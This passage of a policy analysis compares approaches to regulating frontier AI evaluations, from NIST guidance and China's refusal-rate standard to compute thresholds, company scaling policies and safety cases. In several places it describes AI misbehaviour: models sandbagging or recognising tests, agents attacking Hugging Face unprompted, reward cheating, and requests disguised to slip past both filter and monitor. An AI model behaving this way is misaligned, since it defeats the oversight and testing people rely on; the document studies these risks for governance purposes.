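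| Agent tasks | No, though many of the practices apply | NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models |
| Human uplift studies | No | Suggestions from the research organisation RAND; a NIST draft of November 2026 |
| Red-teaming and safeguard tests | No | The Network names none |
| Alignment evaluations | No | The Network names none |
| Interpreting the results | No | NIST AI 800-2 covers how to qualify claims |

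The Network says it started with automated tests because new testing firms will probably run those first, and it may cover the other methods later, so their exclusion doesn't prove that the members disagree about them. For agent tasks and uplift studies, it refers readers to existing guidance. NIST has gone further and, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invited comments by February 2027 on a first draft about uplift evaluations.

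For alignment evaluations, though, the Network gave no references, which fits the earlier finding that the field hasn't agreed on what it is measuring. The lack of guidance on interpreting results may matter even more, since a regulator has to make a decision based on a score. The agreement that remains mostly covers the tests that take the fewest resources to run, and AISI has warned against basing strong claims on those alone. Governments therefore agree most firmly on the tests that carry the least weight in a decision about severe harm.

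The Network's members had listed their points of agreement several months earlier, after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and check the quality of their results. They also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. All eight points concern method or communication, so a developer could meet them all without testing for anything dangerous.

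The members and the companies they met left five questions open:

- Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the property it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack money, people or time?
- How much can they publish without helping someone to reproduce a dangerous capability?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone?

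The question about risk models matters most for regulation. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations don't measure risk, which is true of a test that ranks AI models by their knowledge of chemistry. But a regulator who wants to restrict an AI model because of its chemistry score needs a risk model, and the members had not agreed that evaluators should have one.

Ten members took part (nine countries and the European Union), but their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would be. NIST noted in February 2026 that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft on benchmarks, and the Network then built its guide on that draft. All ten members were willing to put their names to the result, but they might not each have reached the same practices alone.

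The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members discussed open questions about testing agents, which the new guide had excluded. The frontier tests that attracted the most attention that year were of agents.

### Assessments built to order

NIST has gone further in leaving the choice of test open. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on how an organisation can build its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The four-stage method begins with the organisation's own objectives. The organisation puts its AI system through "Events", which it combines with "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks". These Blocks correspond to what it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks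 Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all tests.

This suits a hospital that wants to know whether an AI system can summarise its patients' records, since no general benchmark could measure that. It is much less useful to a regulator, because two developers could both follow the framework, set different objectives and produce results that nobody can compare. The framework standardises test design, which is a step further from a pass criterion than the practices in AI 800-2.

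### Europe's rigour requirement

The procedural approach has its strongest legal basis in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its chapter on models that could pose systemic risks sets out how signatories should test those models. According to the Network, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

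A test has internal validity if its result is true of the setting examined and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. In AISI's network ranges, a misconfigured router threatened internal validity by giving models a head start in Zero Energy. External validity is the degree to which a result also holds under real conditions, and a simulated network without defenders is weak on this. Reproducibility means that different laboratories can repeat a result, which any regulator would need.

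The Code doesn't fix a score for these tests, and each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk, but the external validity requirement in Appendix 3 is still demanding. A tester can establish reproducibility by repeating the test, whereas external validity requires evidence about how the model behaves in the world, or a convincing theory of why the test resembles real conditions, and the field is short of both. A strict reading of the requirement would probably exclude many of the tests that companies use now. If the AI Office accepts a paragraph of plausible explanation instead, companies can meet the requirement without knowing much more about the risk. The AI Office will therefore have to make a substantive judgement about how much evidence is enough, even though the rule concerns procedure.

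### Reporting dangerous-capability tests

Thorough reporting matters most for tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, but openness is also most dangerous there. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for these tests, called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, and comes with a three-page template.

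STREAM covers why the test is relevant to a particular threat, how the test was built and scored, how hard the tester tried to bring out the model's ability, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the developer reached its conclusion from the results. The Network's guide does not cover the last of these. A reader of a STREAM report may still disagree with the developer's conclusion, but can see which result it depended on. For example, if a company writes that its model gives no serious help with a biological weapon, the report should show whether the evidence was a multiple-choice quiz or a trial with people in a laboratory.

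The standard doesn't resolve the Network's question about what to publish. Publishing every question in a biology test would show attackers what experts worry about, and developers could train on the questions. STREAM can work with descriptions and a few examples instead, but outsiders can then verify less.

The amount of access that outside evaluators get affects how much their results are worth. The EU Code calls for appropriate access without defining it in practice. To fill that gap, Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), separated access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for the test. They proposed three levels:

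- **AL1**: the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs ("black-box" access), and gets minimal information.
- **AL2**: the evaluator has partial access to the model's workings ("grey-box" access) and substantial information.
- **AL3**: the evaluator has full access to the model's workings ("white-box" access) and comprehensive information.

The levels describe how much access an evaluator had, so a report could state that the evaluator worked at AL1 and let readers discount the result. This matters most when the evaluator finds nothing, because another week or a version of the model without safeguards might have revealed a problem. More access reduces such misses, though it also creates more opportunities to steal the model's parameters. But access doesn't guarantee a useful result, which is the concern of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026),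 published after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the only public ones are those that commenters chose to release. These commenters mostly asked for wider guidance, though they may not be typical. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil-rights and civil-society groups praised the draft and hoped NIST would strengthen and expand it. The Box Commons, a small organisation, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation and to address testing for certification. It expected people without technical training to use the results for regulatory compliance and insurance.

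The Princeton researchers made the most detailed criticism. They argued that benchmarks measure almost nothing except accuracy, and that NIST should treat reliability as equally important. They divided reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right may be acceptable only if a person checks its work, particularly if one of its errors deletes a database.

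Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but went wrong when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distorted the reliability scores, because a model that confidently gave a right answer looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. Once the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

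The researchers called these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which suggests that at least one newer model can be very consistent on a hard task. But results from a single range reveal little about how it would handle reworded instructions or whether it would, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. Reliability is reassuring in an agent that manages customers' accounts, but it makes a model that can attack networks more dangerous. NIST could adopt the request for repeated runs in both cases, though it would need to tell evaluators to interpret the results in opposite ways.

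Both the Princeton researchers and the Box Commons went beyond procedure in places. The Princeton researchers pointed to aircraft certification, where systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and suggested that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI. The Box Commons wanted NIST to address certification. Procedural guidance seems to prompt such requests, perhaps because people who have a careful measurement want to know whether the result is good enough.

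### A well-run test of the wrong thing

The main objection to this position is that a tester can follow every procedure and still learn nothing about risk. Suppose a developer gives its model 500 multiple-choice questions on virology, keeps a separate set for the final run, repeats each question five times, and publishes the confidence intervals and logs. The developer has followed nearly all of the guides' advice, but nobody knows whether the model would help a person in a laboratory.

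Standardisation can make this worse. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, wrote that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. Questions turn into checkboxes, and finishing the process becomes nearly as important as its purpose. The Network sees a related danger in automated tests, where evaluators drift toward whatever a machine can score. A developer that can choose its own test also has a commercial reason to choose an easy one. Careful statistics could make an irrelevant result look authoritative.

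Supporters of procedural standards can reply that a good procedure also covers the choice of test. Both guides require evaluators to define what they are measuring and to justify the link between the benchmark and that construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a framework in which evaluators first decide whether their claim is about a criterion or about a construct, an abstract ability that they can't observe directly. They then state the claim and look for the kinds of evidence that would support it. Under this framework, the developer in the virology example could claim that its model answers exam questions about viruses, but it would need further evidence to claim that the model is safe to release, and a reader would see that this evidence was missing.

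AISI's disclosure of the router fault in Zero Energy similarly let readers narrow the conclusion themselves, without needing a pass criterion or an agreed theory of cyber risk.

But AISI had no release that depended on the result. A company in the same position might describe the flaw in an appendix and still advertise the score, and under a voluntary guide nobody could make it run a better test. The reply is convincing where someone who reads the report has the authority to reject the choice of test. The AI Office could do that in Europe, but CAISI could not because it tests under voluntary agreements.

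Full reporting also helps less with alignment evaluations than with capability tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Network tells evaluators to report whenever a model says it recognises a test, but adds that a model may recognise one without saying so, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this. Even if an evaluator publishes every transcript, readers may be unable to tell whether the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

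## The case for fixed pass criteria now

When a standard covers only how to run and report a test, someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Supporters of fixed pass criteria want that person to use published criteria. They accept that any criteria set now will be somewhat wrong, but they think flawed public criteria do less damage than decisions officials make in private, provided that someone is required to revise the criteria.

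*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the weeks in the summer of 2026 after a US executive order set up a government review of frontier models before release. The White House kept the review framework secret. The government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in a restricted release. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, but nobody outside the government knew how to qualify.

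De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks it is reasonable for governments to review such models, but objects that developers could not tell in advance whether a model would face review, when the review would end, or how to contest the outcome.

### Publishing the line and keeping the test secret

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in export controls. According to De Mooy, for decades the US government published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key in bits or the performance of a computer chip, but kept its methods of assessment classified. A company could compare its product with the threshold and know its obligations without learning how officials would judge an application.

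De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI. The government would publish its standard of evidence and list which kinds of capability trigger a review, such as automated cyberattacks, but it could keep its red-teaming benchmarks secret. Each review would have a time limit and end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal authority. The government would give written reasons for the outcome, tied to published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government body.

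The encryption analogy works well for procedure but less well for measurement. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so key length has a known relation to what officials care about. Nobody has a comparable unit for a model's ability to attack networks. A product that crosses an encryption threshold needs a licence but may still get one, so the threshold isn't a pass criterion in the full sense. De Mooy's argument likewise gives strong reasons to publish the point at which review begins, but weaker guidance on where to set the limit for releasing a model.

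### China's numerical standard

China has published numerical requirements for both the test and the result. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the first of these in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the registration of those services with the authorities.

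The standard lists 31 risks and sets three tests of a model's answers:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for review by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both reviews |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 of the risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
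| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A provider has to update its banks of test questions at least once a month. Testers draw questions at random and put them to the model. People mark each answer in one set as acceptable or not, while keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check another set. Under the 2024 document, the provider could do all this itself or hire an outside firm. If it did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report, which the provider submitted when it registered the service.

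The pair of refusal tests is well designed. A model could score 100% on safety by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, but it would then exceed the limit on unnecessary refusals.

The safety test is easier to pass than it looks, because the 90% threshold applies to an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a model that answered all 50 unacceptably and everything else well would score about 97.5%. The bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse needs only 20 on that subject, so a model that refused none of them could still pass with a refusal rate of 96%. An average may be tolerable when the risk is an occasional insulting answer, but it would be a poor criterion for instructions on making a weapon, because one good answer could be enough.

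The provider can also write its own questions, within the limits on number and subject, so two companies that both report 92% may have used tests of very different difficulty. The Chinese documents fix the pass mark but leave much of the test to the company being tested, which is the reverse of NIST's guidance. Equal treatment, one of the main reasons for a fixed criterion, requires fixing both the pass mark and the test.

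Most of the 31 risks concern content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

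Neither document requires a test of whether a model could break into a network, help someone build a biological weapon or deceive its developers. In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The requirements and list of risks in the 2025 standard contain no similar passage. Both versions set numerical criteria only for risks that officials already knew how to measure.

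China was probably able to set numerical criteria so early because the committee needed no theory of how models work. The state decides what content is unacceptable, and a reviewer can see a violation by reading the answer. China's example shows that a government can set numerical criteria for AI systems and issue a revised edition within about fourteen months, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could do so for dangerous capabilities. The documents also contain no explanation of why the pass rate is 90% rather than 80% or 99%. The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release models.

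### Counting training compute

Laws in Europe and the United States also set numerical thresholds, but the thresholds are for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute does not directly measure what the model produces. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use a threshold of 10^26, ten times as many.

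A developer can estimate the figure before it starts. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Two trillion more tokens would take it over. No capability test gives a developer that much notice, since the tester needs a model to test.

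The same example shows how crude the measure is, because two trillion extra tokens would not turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and gives three ways it fails. Developers can arrange their training to stay below the threshold. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the main training run can change what a model can do while using too little compute to push the total over the threshold.

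Better algorithms can quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates normal progress with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below both thresholds. A government that never changed its number would cover less capable models at first but miss steadily more capable ones later.

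Compute thresholds are a defensible way to decide which developers the government should require to test or report on their models. De Mooy would combine them with capability evaluations, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. Compute thresholds can't serve as pass criteria, because once a model is trained, its developer can't reduce the compute used to train it.

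### Required tests without a pass mark

Several American proposals would make testing compulsory, which seems close to setting a fixed criterion. The best known is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release the system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

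The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it doesn't define a failing result. The Department would run "standardized and classified" tests, estimate the likelihood of various incidents, and give the developer a report. A company that cooperated fully and got a terrible report could still release its model without breaching the bill. Within 360 days, the Department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible standards, certification and licensing. Testing would therefore become compulsory before there were any pass criteria, and the results would be used to work them out. This order is sensible while the science is unsettled, but it makes little sense if the danger is already here.

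The bill also gives some contested concepts legal definitions. It defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, and its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the second definition covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three. Even with the definition set in law, testers would still have to decide which departures from instructions matter.

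Revision would be difficult. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the 10^26 threshold would stand until Congress enacted a joint resolution. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

OpenAI published its own federal framework on 2 June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) asked what it would take to make that framework work. OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISSI (then still CAISI) before public release. CAISSI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISSI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

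Khan concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". Publicity and liability may be enough to discipline a company over most harms, but they do little about a catastrophe, which a later lawsuit cannot undo. The deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISSI is busiest. Khan suggests more funding or a different default, such as a limited extension. OpenAI also did not define "severe risk" or the measurements for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors). Whoever writes those measurements will in effect decide what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wanted CAISSI to develop the missing methods with the industry.

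De Mooy also wants release to be the default when time runs out, but would let the government continue a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave its reasons. OpenAI's framework would not give CAISSI that option. A default to release seems reasonable when an official can override it with published reasons, but much riskier without that power.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a proposal that Khan describes as modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. Of the three proposals, only this one needs a pass criterion to function, because an agency that stops a release has to say what the model failed, while an evaluator that only advises can simply describe the result.

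### What happened to the companies' own lines

Frontier developers have been trying out fixed criteria since 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed that if a model reached a stated capability threshold, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, it would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined the second and third safety levels in detail but deliberately left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, expecting to define them as it learned more.

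The commitments had real effects. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It has taken such precautions when it was unsure whether a model had passed the threshold.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. The company also sets public goals in new roadmaps and grades itself against them, but these goals aren't hard commitments.

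Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards envisaged for the higher levels. The third reason, which bears directly on pass criteria, was that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

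By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the fifth version in under five months. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some thresholds still contain numbers. For example, one for automated research is met if AI appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. The number is precise, but to apply it people must agree on how to measure progress, what the baseline rate was, and how much of the change AI caused.

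Anthropic explained its change at length, but other companies have loosened their wording with less explanation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind's policy had given double the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but the next version said only "historical rates". It also dropped numerical benchmarks from its cyber thresholds. xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or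 lowered its standards.

OpenAI's models moved quickly through its capability levels for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as "High" for the first time, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. About seven months later, on 1 September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next and highest level, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after that, with the strongest cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of testers. The threshold changed how OpenAI released the model but did not prevent its release.

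### Revised in use, or abandoned under pressure

On one reading of this record, the criteria improved with use. The companies wrote their thresholds before the models existed, found that some could not be measured, and rewrote them. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the levels whose requirements it doubted it could meet, and said so openly, which is better than leaving the commitment in place and breaking it later. An unrevised policy would be worse, given how much the models have changed since 2023.

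Critics say Anthropic relaxed its safety criteria when they would have constrained the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" and that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it matches the plain wording of the 2025 version of the policy.

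Both readings fit part of the evidence. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could apply at what it called reasonable cost, and loosened the commitments that might have required it to stop while competitors continued. Its difficulties with biology testing were real, and any honest tester would have had them. But ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason to redefine the threshold, and doesn't by itself explain dropping the promise to pause, so the critics seem closer to the truth on that point.

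The companies' retreat isn't necessarily an argument against fixed criteria in law. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but a legal criterion would apply to all of them, and none could change it on its own. Existing law only partly achieves this. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. But because the developer writes the framework, the law gives it a reason to keep its commitments weak and vague. A criterion written by the government would remove that incentive.

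A regulator with the same biology tests as Anthropic would be just as unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Legislators could avoid this problem by making a specific test result the criterion, such as completing a named network range in half of all attempts. Everyone would then know whether a model had met the criterion, apart from sampling error near the threshold, though they might still disagree about how much danger the result indicated.

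Such a line would also need frequent attention. A government that had set its criterion at AISI's Zero Energy range would have had to decide by December 2026 whether to halt two OpenAI models, impose conditions on them or move the line, under scrutiny from the company's lawyers. Supporters of fixed criteria can argue that a criterion is meant to force such decisions, and that this one would at least have been public. But their argument depends on someone deciding beforehand what must happen when a model crosses the line and who may change the line, and most of the American proposals leave out one or both.

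## The case for judging developers' safety arguments instead of test scores

Officials can conclude much less from a model's failure on a range like Zero Energy than from its success, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a longer run. Some researchers think this makes test scores the wrong thing to regulate. They want the developer to explain why its system is safe enough, and someone outside the company to judge both the explanation and whether the company does what it describes. Test results would be only part of the evidence.

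### What a failed attempt leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the technical argument for this view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a dangerous task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers drew out the model's best performance.

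Their clearest example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime, from Google's security researchers, then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A regulator that failed any model scoring above 50% would have passed GPT-4 Turbo on the first result and failed it on the second.

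McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a larger computing budget, so testers can still miss a lot of ability even if later models depend less on scaffolds, as Barnett and Thiergart thought they might.

The claim about upper bounds seems too strong for weak models. If skilled testers spend months on a model and it never writes a working program, officials can safely assume it won't take over a network. Tests that find no dangerous abilities are least informative about models near the threshold, which are the ones a regulator has to decide about.

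Barnett and Thiergart accept that a clean test result could in principle provide some evidence that a model can't be misused in dangerous ways. The testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, and a company can help them by providing a version without safety training or letting them train the model further. With that help they could probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a foreign intelligence service. But they lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters, because the attackers can then do everything the testers did. The value of a clean result therefore depends partly on the company's computer security, which capability tests don't measure.

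Risks from a system acting on its own are even harder to test for, because the system might use abilities that the testers never found or deliberately do badly on the test. Developers also use tests to predict what the next model will be able to do. If they find no early signs of a dangerous ability, they assume that they can keep scaling up for a while. That assumption fails if the ability appears before the next scheduled test, or at the same time as the signs that should have preceded it.

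OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff made limited internal use of a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It concluded that gradual release is valuable, a conclusion that also suits its commercial interest in selling models. But the account supports Barnett and Thiergart's point, because OpenAI caught the problem by watching the model in use and was able to withdraw it.

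### Safety outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that even a perfect capability test would leave out most of what determines the harm. It gives the example of phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email can be ordinary because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are general biology questions.

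Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners. They want outsiders to lead red-teaming and use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. A developer has a reason not to look for the strongest possible attack using its own model, because if it built one, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to attackers.

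Their essay is mostly about misuse, and even there they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The reply seems right, though it disagrees with the essay less than the two titles suggest.

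The incidents of 2026 seem to strengthen this case. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a malicious user telling them to. A stronger sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software) might have stopped them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the agents' tendency to attack was a property of the models that training can change.

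*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a related split between professions. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. People who work on frontier AI mostly study the model before anyone has chosen a use. A standard based on the developer's whole argument has to connect the two approaches by requiring the developer either to name the intended users, safeguards and conditions or to defend the model for every use customers might find.

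### How a safety case is built

A developer's safety argument usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines this as a report in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

Suppose that a company wants to sell a model that can take over a weakly defended network. A much shortened safety case might contain four parts:

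- The claim: selling the model to verified businesses for a year, with its safeguards on, will give attackers little help that they couldn't get elsewhere.
- The argument: an attacker would have to obtain an account, get harmful requests past a filter, and finish before the company's monitoring caught them.
- The evidence: in red-teaming, the filter stopped 99% of harmful requests, and monitoring caught 90% of the rest. Outside experts have also reviewed the identity checks and the security around the model's parameters.
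- The rebuttals: thieves might copy the parameters, real attackers might be better than the red team, and a request that fools the filter might also fool the monitoring. The company has to answer each of these or narrow its claim.

The figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer would check whether the filter and the monitoring fail independently. Of 10,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the filter. If the failures are independent, about 10 of those also escape the monitoring. But an attacker who disguises a request as routine maintenance may fool both, and then nearly all 100 could escape. The company's two test results are the same either way, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would miss a nearly tenfold difference in risk.

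A longer argument is also more likely to fail, because it usually depends on more assumptions. If a safety case needs five assumptions to hold, and each is independently 95% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. A reviewer could therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to accept the whole case.

This company argues that its safeguards will control the model, because it can't argue that the model is unable to attack networks. The developer of a weaker model could make that second argument, which is simpler but depends on clean test results. A developer could also argue that a capable model can be trusted to behave without tight controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. These arguments are more ambitious, and both would need much better evidence about alignment than researchers can currently supply.

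Safety cases therefore still have the weaknesses of testing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often rest on two doubtful premises: that a model can't do harm with an ability it didn't show in tests, and that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. The advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to write such premises down, so others can challenge them.

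In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the foundations of existing work on frontier AI safety cases and offer a worked case of their own. Buhl and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that more needed to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has moved part of the way towards requiring safety cases of itself. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it gathered what it called more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that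 developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes and find gaps. They should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Hiding the reasoning is meant to keep it useful to monitors, since a model might otherwise learn to write whatever scored well.

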